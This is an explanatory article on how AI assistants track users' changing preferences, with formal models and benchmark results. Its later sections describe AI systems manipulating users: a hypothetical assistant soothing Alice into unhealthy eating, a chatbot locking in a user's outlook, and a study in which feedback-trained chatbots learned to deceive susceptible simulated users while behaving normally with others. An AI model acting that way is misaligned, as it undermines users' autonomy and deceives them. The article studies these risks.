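# Preference drift and faithful representation by AI agents

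## What it means to represent someone whose wishes change

An AI assistant that shops, makes bookings and answers mail for one person over months or years has to act on an estimate of what that person wants, even as their wishes change. How it can keep serving them faithfully is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably act in accordance with people's values. Most alignment methods treat a person's preferences as fixed.

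Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty with an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard what she said earlier and order her fast food. Refusing would override what Alice is asking for now, but placing the order would abandon her earlier instruction in the very situation she gave it for.

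Alice is the principal, the person on whose behalf someone else acts. The assistant is her representative, an agent that makes choices for her over time based on an estimate of what she wants. The word "principal" comes from economics, where an employer sets incentives so that an employee will work for the employer's profit. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the term to AI and noted a difference. Employees have desires of their own, which are the source of misalignment in the economists' models, but a machine need not have any. The paper therefore attributes misalignment in AI entirely to missing information, because if we knew the correct reward function, we could program it in. Alice's case doesn't fit that view easily, since she has told her assistant what she wants twice, quite clearly, and it still can't determine what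 to do.

### How an agent learns what someone wants

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, higher for what the person likes better. A policy is the agent's rule of conduct: for each situation, the probability that it takes each action. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

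$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(x_t, y_t)\Big]$$

where $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $y_t$ is the action, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The situation and the action carry a time index. The reward function $r$ does not, so the same yardstick measures Alice's salad in January and her salad ten years on.

The agent cannot observe $r$ directly, so it infers it from Alice's behaviour. It may watch her choices, ask her to rate or compare options, or rely on what she says she wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the assumption that usually links such evidence to preferences, which is that people tend to pick the better option and their mistakes are random. The probability of a choice $c$ is then proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where $U$ is how much the person values the outcome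 and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a salad is worth one unit more to Alice than a burger. Under this formula, she chooses salad about 73 per cent of the time, and the other 27 per cent is treated as random error.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, applies the same idea to pairs of answers. People say which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict the scores behind their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

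Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) object in *AssistanceZero* that this training gives a system little reason to stay unsure about what its user wants. It aims at a single highly rated reply, which discourages the system from asking questions. They favour the assistance game instead, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formulated in 2016. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, the human's, but only the human can see the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. A robot that learns its owner likes coffee in the morning should keep the aim of serving its owner and get better at it, rather than come to want coffee itself. All it needs to carry over from the past is a probability distribution over $\theta$. This is the cleanest form of a preference estimate, the agent's current record of what the principal wants.

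One of their examples shows how such an estimate determines what a robot does. A person values paperclips at $\theta$ apiece and staples at $1-\theta$, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Ninety paperclips are worth $90\theta$ and the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, so the robot should make only paperclips when its average estimate of $\theta$ is above 5/9. If the person's $\theta$ then falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the robot doesn't notice, it keeps making 90 paperclips, which are now worth 18 to the person, when 90 staples would be worth 72.

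The original game cannot represent that mishap, because its definition makes $\theta$ static. Chance draws $\theta$ once, before play begins, and the human sees it. A decade later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still starts from an objective that the human knows and the robot at first does not. Either assumption may fail for Alice, since her goal may have changed and she may not be entirely sure what it is.

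Corrections are easy to interpret when the goal is fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than $10^{400}$ possible designs the player had in mind. In one episode, the assistant builds the walls too high, the player breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the remaining excess blocks. Players needed significantly fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But the player's intended house stays the same throughout the game, so a broken block never means that the player has stopped wanting high walls.

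### Five explanations of one burger

A request for fast food is harder to interpret. Alice's circumstances or information may have changed, she may have given in to temptation, or she may have come to care about different things. The assistant may also have misunderstood her from the start.

Suppose a user with a rule against unhealthy food is on a motorway at eleven at night. She has to take a medicine with food, and the only open kitchen sells burgers. She wants to be healthy as much as before, but her rule was shorthand for that goal, and she didn't have this situation in mind when she made it. The assistant can order the burger without changing its record of her values. Carroll and colleagues have a milder case of the same kind: someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want the assistant to serve another one, and it is debatable whether that should count as a change in their reward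 function at all.

New information is different because it should permanently change what the assistant does. If a second doctor tells Alice that the first one misread her tests and that her diet was never the problem, she still values the same things but has a new belief about how to get them. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to model this as a change in her reward function, but they warn that separating beliefs from preferences involves a moral choice. If the assistant's score depends on what Alice believes, it can raise the score by deceiving her. One could instead judge its conduct by what she would want if her beliefs were correct, but then someone has to decide which beliefs are correct.

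A lapse is a departure from a preference that the person still holds, as when Alice comes home exhausted, orders the burger and later regrets it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) examined how a system could learn preferences from such behaviour. If the system treats lapses as random errors, it will infer that a daily smoker who wishes to quit likes smoking, because temptation pulls the same way every time. They therefore added hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1+d$. Under this rule, a person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23), but on the thirtieth day prefers 100 dollars immediately to 110 dollars the next day (100 against 55), even though they value money just as before.

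They also tested how people interpret such cases. Subjects saw the path of a walker who heads for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and ends up inside it. Those who had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the café rated temptation as the best explanation. Those who hadn't tended to think that the walker didn't know of a nearer shop or simply liked this one. In a further test, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker really preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the human judges (plus or minus 7 points) agreed. An algorithm that didn't account for temptation would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. Because the margin of error includes an even split, the human result is weak evidence that people recognise a lapse when they see one. It better supports the view that three choices don't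 settle the matter, and that observers' judgments depend heavily on the history they know. Alice's assistant knows her original instruction, so it will be inclined to interpret changes in her wishes as lapses.

Sometimes a person's values really do change. Over a year, Alice thinks about how she wants to live and decides that long, careless dinners with friends matter more to her than her test results. She says so on a calm morning, when no burger is tempting her. This is preference drift proper, a change over time in what the principal wants. (Some writers also use the phrase for a change in an AI system's own goals, which is a different subject.) *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) uses $M^*_t$ for what the user wants at time $t$ and $\hat{M}_t$ for the agent's memory of it. In this notation, drift is a change in $M^*_t$, and an update is a change in $\hat{M}_t$, meaning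 a revision of the estimate that changes how the agent acts.

Sometimes $M^*_t$ has not changed and $\hat{M}_t$ was wrong from the start. By "unhealthy" Alice meant salty, because of her blood pressure. The assistant wrote down "no fast food", but the low-salt wrap she is asking for today was always fine. Agents also make such errors when the request contains no ambiguous word. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes a test in which shopping agents received requests that gave two qualities equal weight, such as a laptop's lightness and its battery life. When one quality was mentioned first, the agent bought the product that was best on it, among those it had inspected, in 45 of 50 runs. With the order reversed, it bought the product that was best on the other quality in 41 of 50. The agents explained that the user wanted to prioritise whatever the request mentioned first, though no user had said so. Anyone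 who saw only the purchases would think the user's preference had changed. *CAVEAT* calls this "objective drift", which is an unhelpful name because only the agent has drifted.

Carroll and colleagues are pessimistic about distinguishing these explanations in practice. A learning method treats whatever it fails to model as part of the preference, so a method that doesn't model skill will infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. They therefore use the term "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, moods and appetites as well as values, and they leave open which changes in it should count as changes of preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more discouraging result from Armstrong and Mindermann, who found that even favouring simple explanations can't rule out the possibility that people systematically choose what they like least.

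That last result is about inference from behaviour without further assumptions, but the assistant can also ask Alice. It will often learn more by asking her whether tonight is an exception than by observing another month of her orders, though the temptation that led to the order may also affect her answer.

Some recent tests of long-term assistants avoid the problem by deciding in advance how the user's preferences will change. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) generates histories in which preferences appear, shift or fade, with the signs scattered through many conversations. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a script sets the old value, the new value, the session after which the change takes effect, and whether the user shows the change openly, faintly or not at all. The designers can then mark exactly when acting on the old value is wrong, but no such script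 exists for Alice.

### How an agent fixes preferences in place

The simplest way for an assistant to hold Alice to her old wishes is to keep using an outdated estimate of them. She changed her mind long ago, but nothing prompted an update, so the assistant still turns down burgers for her based on a wish she no longer has. This requires no bad intent, and the estimate may once have been perfectly accurate.

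An assistant can also change what Alice herself wants. Carroll and colleagues continue her story with an assistant whose training rewarded it for her future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries about her health brings more satisfaction than urging her to eat well year after year. So it soothes her and supports her in routine unhealthy eating, and in the end she is truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might have found the outcome horrifying. Their formal model of such cases, the Dynamic Reward MDP, lets a person's reward function change in response to what the agent does. An agent can also keep in place a preference that would otherwise have changed, which is called lock-in. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that optimises for the outlook its user, Charlie, had at the start, and so encourages unhealthy patterns of thought that he was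 bound to question later.

Or the assistant can refuse to revise its estimate of what Alice wants. If it is certain that her first instruction expresses what she really wants, it will treat every later request for fast food as a lapse and every reason she offers as an excuse, so she can't convince it that she has changed. Even a well-built assistant could do this, because she told it to refuse *any* future request, which comes close to telling it to ignore the best evidence it would ever get. An assistant can also keep an outdated estimate less noticeably, by never asking her what she wants now.

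The assistant should not simply do whatever Alice said last. That would keep it from being stubborn, but it would make her first request pointless, because she wanted help with the moments when she would ask for something else. After every bad evening, the assistant would also record that she likes burgers. With the discounting figures above, it would give her the 100 dollars every time, and she would never get the 110 she had planned to wait for.

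An assistant that always follows Alice's first instruction will miss her real changes of mind, while one that always follows her latest request will act on her lapses. The assistant can't avoid both errors as long as lapses and changes of mind look alike from outside. Which error it should risk depends on how often people in Alice's position really change their minds, how much each mistake would harm her, and whether the assistant is entitled to revise her stated values without her.

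## How an agent tracks changing preferences, and why its record goes stale

How quickly Alice's assistant should stop acting on an old preference depends on how often it expects her to change her mind. Suppose, for example, that each week she gives the assistant one sign of whether she still wants it to refuse unhealthy food. The sign may be an order, a remark about her diet or a reply to a question, and it reflects her actual preference 80 per cent of the time.

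### One signal a week

An assistant that assumes Alice's preferences are fixed only has to count the signals for and against the restriction. It starts from even odds that she wants it. A signal in favour is four times as likely if she wants the restriction as if she doesn't (0.8 against 0.2), so each one multiplies the odds by four, and each contrary signal divides them by four. After 20 signals in favour, the odds are $4^{20}$ to one, about a trillion to one, and it takes 20 contrary signals to bring them back to even.

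The assistant would usually need more than 20 weeks to get back to even odds, because a fifth of Alice's new signals are wrong. It makes up an average of 0.6 of a signal each week (0.8 minus 0.2), so it needs about 33 weeks. If a fifth of her signals before the change were also wrong, the assistant takes as long, on average, to unlearn a preference as Alice spent holding it.

A second assistant allows for the possibility that she changes her mind between one signal and the next. The probability it assigns to this is the change rate, $h$. Let $p_{t-1}$ be its confidence, after last week's signal, that she wants the restriction. Before looking at this week's signal, it adjusts that figure for a possible change in either direction:

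$$\bar p_t = (1-h)\,p_{t-1} + h\,(1-p_{t-1})$$

It then takes account of the signal by Bayes' rule. If the signal favours the restriction,

$$p_t = \frac{0.8\,\bar p_t}{0.8\,\bar p_t + 0.2\,(1-\bar p_t)}$$

and if the signal is contrary, 0.8 and 0.2 change places. Setting $h$ to zero gives the first assistant again.

Now let $h$ be 5 per cent. However many consistent signals Alice gives, $\bar p_t$ can't rise above 0.95, and the assistant's confidence settles at about 0.98. When a contrary signal arrives, the first step lowers that confidence from 0.98 to 0.93, and the second lowers it to 0.78. Another contrary signal lowers it to 0.43, so the assistant now thinks it more likely than not that she has dropped the restriction. Other change rates give very different results.

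| Assumed weekly change rate | Confidence after a long consistent run | After one contrary signal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (after 20 signals) | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 1% | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

This is a simple hidden Markov model, a standard tool for tracking something that changes unseen. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) recommend viewing an assistant's memory the same way, with each message treated as partial and noisy evidence of the user's present state, which may change without anyone saying so.

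An assistant that updates faster will also mistake more lapses for changes. Suppose Alice still wants the restriction but has a bad fortnight at work and orders burgers in both weeks. The assistant with the 5 per cent rate lowers its probability that she still wants the restriction to 0.43 and, if it acts on whichever possibility is likelier, stops refusing her. Two ordinary weeks then bring the probability back to 0.92, so the error is short, but it will recur. Even for someone who never wavers, chance alone makes two successive signals wrong 4 per cent of the time, which gives about two false alarms a year.

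Lapses make this worse because the formula treats each week's error as independent. One stressful month can produce four contrary signals with a single cause, but the assistant would count them as four separate pieces of evidence and its estimate would fall to 0.06. It could add a third possibility to its model, that Alice is going through a bad patch, but it would then need to know how long her bad patches usually last.

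The change rate is therefore an assumption about how often Alice's preferences change. A rate of 5 per cent a week means she changes her mind about this restriction every 20 weeks on average. That rate sounds high for a decision about her health and low for what she wants to watch in the evening. An assistant could estimate the rate from her past changes, but she may have changed any one preference only once or twice, or never, and the assistant can't work out which row of the table to use from her two burgers.

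### What surveys can say about the two numbers

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected some of the data needed to set a change rate. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and gathered 83,024 ratings. In each survey, people rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, and listed and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six again. Complete ratings were available for 470 events that had happened or were under way. For 17.5 per cent of these, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points.

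That figure depends on what counts as a change. It is 69.6 per cent with a threshold of one point and 6.6 per cent with a threshold of four. Li and colleagues chose three to capture large changes. They didn't compare these ratings with ratings of preferences unaffected by any event, so some of the change may come from ordinary inconsistency in how people fill in a scale. The participants were also unusual, as 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40. Because participants reported plans, the study provides less evidence about illness, bereavement or losing a job, which people rarely schedule.

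These figures can still be roughly converted to a weekly rate. In the events that qualified, 2.6 of the six ratings moved on average, so about one rating in 13 made a large move within two weeks (leaving out events where only one rating moved, or all six). That is nearly 4 per cent a week, close to the 5 per cent in the example. But people had chosen the six preferences they expected the event to affect, so the rate for preferences in general is presumably lower.

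The example's other number, the 80 per cent reliability of Alice's signals, can also be checked. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Every session included the same six pairs twice each, with the presentation shuffled so that people wouldn't remember them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same question about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. If all of that is noise, people's answers are right 80 to 94 per cent of the time, which puts Alice's signals at the unreliable end of the range.

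Some of the variation in people's answers doesn't look like noise, though. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Pure noise would make models from sessions a few days apart differ as much as models from sessions a fortnight apart. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them or got bored, and their choices alone can't show which.

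A single change rate is also too crude for someone with many preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) points out that drift is usually partial. A user who liked concise answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate, so an agent that fades all its old evidence at the same rate loses knowledge it still needs. The paper's method keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When a new error exceeds that average, the method increases its uncertainty only about the features involved in the error.

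They tested the method on ratings that 1,500 people had given to replies from 21 language models, with simulated shifts in some users' preferences. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at one rate. It also reacts to a single surprising outcome, so one burger could reopen the question of Alice's diet. Reopening the question is safer than concluding that she has changed, but this method cannot tell a lapse from a change either.

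### How language-model assistants keep their records

Assistants built on language models usually keep their records as text rather than probabilities. The model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the surrounding software has to put any earlier information the model needs into the prompt. The software can supply the full history of past conversations, until that grows too long for the model to read. It can also retrieve only the passages that most resemble each new request. Or the model can keep a summary and decide, after each batch of conversations, what to retain, change or drop.

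*VitaBench 2.0* compared these three methods on delivery, in-store and travel tasks for 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 50.3 per cent with the full history, 45.4 per cent with an edited summary and 43.0 per cent with retrieval. Some weaker models did better with a shorter record. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 21.0 per cent with the full history to 27.0 with a summary and 26.1 with retrieval. Condensing the history plausibly helps models that can't process a long one well, but removes information that other models could use.

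Better records would solve only part of the problem. Claude models averaged only 51.2 per cent even when the test gave them the users' true preferences. They often failed to act on those preferences, and a common mistake among the agents was to pick whatever was popular or highly rated.

An agent that keeps any of these records also needs a way to find out that the record is wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* proposes a loop called PAHF. Before acting, the agent searches its notes for anything relevant to the request. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks the user and writes down the answer. Then it acts. If it brings the wrong drink, for example, the user corrects it, and the agent looks for the note most similar to the correction. If the match is close enough, it rewrites that note; otherwise it adds a new one.

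Asking the user helps when the agent can tell that information is missing, but an outdated note looks the same as a current one. If the note lists Coke as the user's favourite drink, the agent brings Coke and learns that the preference has changed when the user corrects it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* proves that, without corrections, the expected number of mistakes after preferences change grows in proportion to the number of tasks. An agent that updates after its first mistake following each change makes only about one mistake per change.

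The experiments used language models to play the users and changed the users' profiles halfway through. On household tasks, an agent that could ask questions but received no corrections succeeded 54.1 per cent of the time before the change and 35.7 per cent after it. An agent with no memory succeeded on 44.8 per cent of the later tasks, so the outdated notes were worse than having none. The ask-only agent had largely stopped asking because its notes left no ambiguity to resolve. An agent that could ask questions and also received corrections succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time before the change and 68.8 per cent after it. Outdated notes did less damage in online shopping, where the ask-only agent succeeded 56.0 per cent of the time after the change, compared with 27.0 per cent for the agent without memory.

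These simulated users corrected the agent's mistakes, and their corrections reflected what they really wanted, so it makes sense to rewrite a note about such users after one correction. In the earlier calculation, this amounts to treating a direct statement as much more reliable than a weekly signal. If a contrary statement is right 99 per cent of the time, the confidence of the assistant with the 5 per cent change rate falls from 0.98 to 0.13 in one step. But Alice's request for fast food was also a direct statement, and her case is hard because she warned the assistant in advance not to rely on it.

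### Changes that nobody announces

A user can correct an assistant only after she notices something it did. Often the first evidence is news about her life, from which the assistant would have to infer that her preferences may have changed. Li and colleagues built a test for this, using the rates from their human study. A program generates a user with connected preferences and then puts her through life events, each with a 15 per cent chance of changing two to five of those preferences. The user mentions the event in conversation but doesn't say what she now prefers.

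Language models write the rest of the user's conversations around this script. Each history covers six months and averages about 163,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a 400-page book. The test has 360 users and 4,245 questions, each of which asks which of five possible replies suits the user best. If her preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits her old preference.

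One of the invented users owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories and images. By December, after a fire at the restaurant, a national award, and other events, she prefers plain steps. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The outdated reply describes a lone advocate walking past shuttered shops, while the correct one gives her three things to do in the debate.

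Li and colleagues gave the full test to 25 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini.
- **Google:** Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite; 3 Pro and Flash; 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite.
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.2 per cent and GPT-5 scored 13.5. Random guessing would give 20 per cent, and ten models scored below that. Scoring below chance was possible because Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history, about 9 per cent of the candidates. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail in everyday use.

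The 25 models scored slightly lower on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, averaging 25.1 per cent and 27.9 per cent. When they chose a wrong reply, it was the outdated one 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly. All 25 models showed the same tendency, so the effect is probably real. But about 70 per cent of the wrong replies did not reflect an old preference.

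Li and colleagues isolated the problem better in a smaller experiment with two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. On 200 questions with the full history, the models scored 28.5 and 63.5 per cent. They were then given only the relevant conversations: those expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. The scores were no higher, at 27.0 and 58.0 per cent, so the length of the history wasn't the cause of the errors. Adding one sentence that stated the change outright raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, but Astra still got about half of the questions wrong. Some of those errors may come from the replies themselves, since both models could identify the preference expressed in a reply in only about 82 per cent of cases.

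It is less clear whether the models *should* have inferred each change. Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases. That shows what people would guess about an invented user, but their survey suggests that such a guess would often be wrong about a real one, because more than four in five events did not bring a cluster of large changes. Another user in the test enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct frameworks. If a real user were promoted, the assistant would have a reason to check whether she still likes Socratic discussion, but only a weak reason to assume that she doesn't.

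The models' errors are harder to justify when the user goes on to show what she now prefers. In about two thirds of the histories, the new preference came up more often than the old one. An assistant using the update formula would grow more confident with each new sign, but more evidence didn't reliably make the models more accurate. In histories written by o3, their accuracy averaged 20.8 per cent when the new preference came up more often and 34.4 per cent when the old one did. Accuracy was also lower when the new preference came up more often in histories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was higher only in those written by Gemini 3 Flash, by about three points.

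On the changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 per cent with the full history, but between 40 and 43 per cent with retrieved passages. Retrieval looks for text that resembles the current request, and news of a diagnosis or a promotion doesn't resemble a request for a pep talk. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of the questions, compared with the 22.1 per cent expected from a random draw of the same size. Writing notes also lowered scores. Astra and Argon read the relevant conversations, wrote notes with an instruction to record any changed preference, and answered from the notes alone. They scored 21.5 and 42.0 per cent, less than when they answered from the conversations themselves.

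Chao and colleagues tested a wider range of unannounced changes, including changes in the user's circumstances. Their 400 invented scenarios contain two types of these changes, which they call implicit conflicts. In the first, the user's earlier and later remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up the utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the second, a change in one thing affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

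They tested each conflict in three ways. The first was a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second was a request for a bike maintenance plan, worded as if the user still rode every day. The third was a request for a commuting plan for the week, for which the assistant had to remember the leg unprompted. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2 per cent overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 per cent. The table compares Gemini with CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' prototype memory system, which scored 68.0 per cent.

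| System and type of conflict | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same subject | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on effect | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMEM, same subject | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMEM, knock-on effect | 89% | 75% | 43% |

When asked about the old information, Gemini usually identified it as out of date, but it usually went along with a user who spoke as if the information were still true. This matters for Alice, who may speak out of habit as if she still follows a diet she has abandoned.

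CUPMEM acts earlier, when a new message arrives. It decides which older memories the message calls into question, including memories about related subjects, and stops later answers from relying on those it retires. Chao and colleagues built it on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that scores 8.7 per cent without it. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems at 17.8 per cent, lacks this step. When new evidence came in, LightMem retrieved the conflicting old entry about 60 per cent of the time but judged only 3.3 per cent of those entries to need an update, so old and new entries remained together in its memory.

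Every scenario in this test contains a conflict, so an agent would lose few points for retiring memories too readily, as the fast-updating assistant does with Alice's bad fortnight. Some of the intended conclusions are also too strong. A cyclist with a broken leg needs another way to get to work this month but probably still likes bicycles, so the assistant should suspend its note rather than delete it. In another scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland mentions a bark scorpion in their boot and relentless dry heat. The intended conclusion is that they no longer live in Portland, but they might be on holiday.

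### Scoring what an agent should have forgotten

An answer can contain a person's current preferences and their old ones together, and a test that only checks for the current ones will give it full marks. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a score that also takes marks off for outdated material. For each question, they list the items that a good answer must include and the outdated items that it must leave out. Let $P$ be the share of required items that the answer includes and $F$ the share of outdated items that it leaves out. The score is

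$$\max\big(0,\; P - \lambda(1-F)\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{out}}}{N_{\text{in}} + N_{\text{out}}}$$

where $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of items on the two lists. Suppose Alice asks for a dinner menu that should reflect three of her current tastes and avoid two that she has dropped. A menu that gets all three right but includes one of the old ones has $P = 1$, $F = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, and scores 0.8 instead of 1.

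Uddin and colleagues applied this score to simulated conversations with ten invented professionals, covering a week, a month and a quarter. They added up the results of three kinds of task, for a maximum of 300 points. Six systems with a separate memory lost an average of 18.2 points for outdated material after a week of conversations and 29.5 after a quarter. For language models that read the conversations directly, the loss fell from 32.6 points to 17.8. It fell because the longer histories no longer fitted into their prompts, not because the models had become better at telling old information from new. Relevant information dropped out, including much of the outdated material that would have lost them points.

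Each invented user revises or withdraws more than 400 pieces of information over three months, counting tasks and expenses as well as tastes. Uddin and colleagues argue that real people would be harder to track, because they contradict themselves and leave changes unstated. They may be right, but real people probably also change less often, so a system tuned to these invented users would be tuned for too much change.

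Among the errors Uddin and colleagues examined, outdated memory did the most harm to recommendations. They looked at 25 wrong answers for each kind of task from the system that did best on it. When the system had to recall what the user had said, 18 of the errors came from retrieving only part of it. When it had to recommend something, 16 came from relying on preferences the user had given up. For example, one user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels, but the agent suggested a historical biography.

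## What has been observed in people who use AI systems

An agent rewarded for a person's satisfaction may have an influence incentive, meaning that every policy that earns the highest reward also changes how the person's preferences develop. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can act on such an incentive. Chatbots trained on ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate those who were susceptible. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to pick them out and behaved normally with the rest.

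Because Williams and colleagues controlled the training, their experiment shows that optimising for approval can produce a manipulative chatbot. It can't show how people respond, because language models played the users and the researchers chose which ones would be susceptible. Later studies have examined real conversations, real ratings and the choices people make after using a chatbot, but rarely all three together.

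### Value judgements in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

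Language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe" for each of the three problems. In a check on 5,000 other conversations, the small model discarded about 12 per cent of those the larger one rated moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

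For each problem, the rate of severe cases was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. False beliefs were the most common, at 0.076 per cent. Milder cases were more frequent. Sharma and colleagues analysed 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements. If these all came from the main sample, they made up about one in 190 conversations. For all three problems combined, the rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in those about software development.

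In a typical case of value distortion, a user describes a partner's behaviour and repeatedly asks who is in the wrong. Claude calls the partner toxic and tells the user to leave, without asking what the user wants from the relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

The ratings depend on how a user reaches a judgement, not on what the judgement is. Suppose a user asks what a good person would do for a friend in an abusive relationship, and Claude asks questions until the user reaches a conclusion. Under the instructions, this counts as "none", even if the user's view has changed a lot. In another example, a user wants to study art but their parents favour engineering. If Claude says the parents are right and art leads to unemployment, that one confident answer is enough for "moderate". In a "severe" conversation, a user might ask about divorce, parenting,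 career and money, and say they trust Claude's judgement above their own. If a user disagrees with Claude, that counts as a sign that they are working out their own values.

That is a reasonable way to tell influence from reflection when a transcript is the only evidence, but it can err in both directions. A user might follow Claude's advice because it is good, and still agree with it ten years later. A chatbot could also change a user's values a great deal through well-chosen questions and get a perfect rating. The instructions exclude conversations in which Claude merely endorses values the user already holds, so the therapy chatbot that keeps Charlie in his old outlook could pass every time. The reported rates of value distortion are therefore almost no evidence about lock-in.

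Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as users regretting a message that Claude had drafted for them. They found such signs for actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations and for false beliefs in 0.048 per cent, but found none for value judgements. This is only weak evidence that no harm of that kind occurred, because they analysed each conversation on its own and could detect a change in someone's values only if the person noticed it, regretted it and told Claude before the conversation ended.

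### What users reward

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a thumbs up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, and above average when users had adopted a false belief. People apparently dislike being led astray once they realise it, but those who have adopted a false belief usually don't.

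These ratings don't prove that users preferred to be steered, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The share of problematic conversations rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. The new models may have contributed, but different users may also have started leaving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

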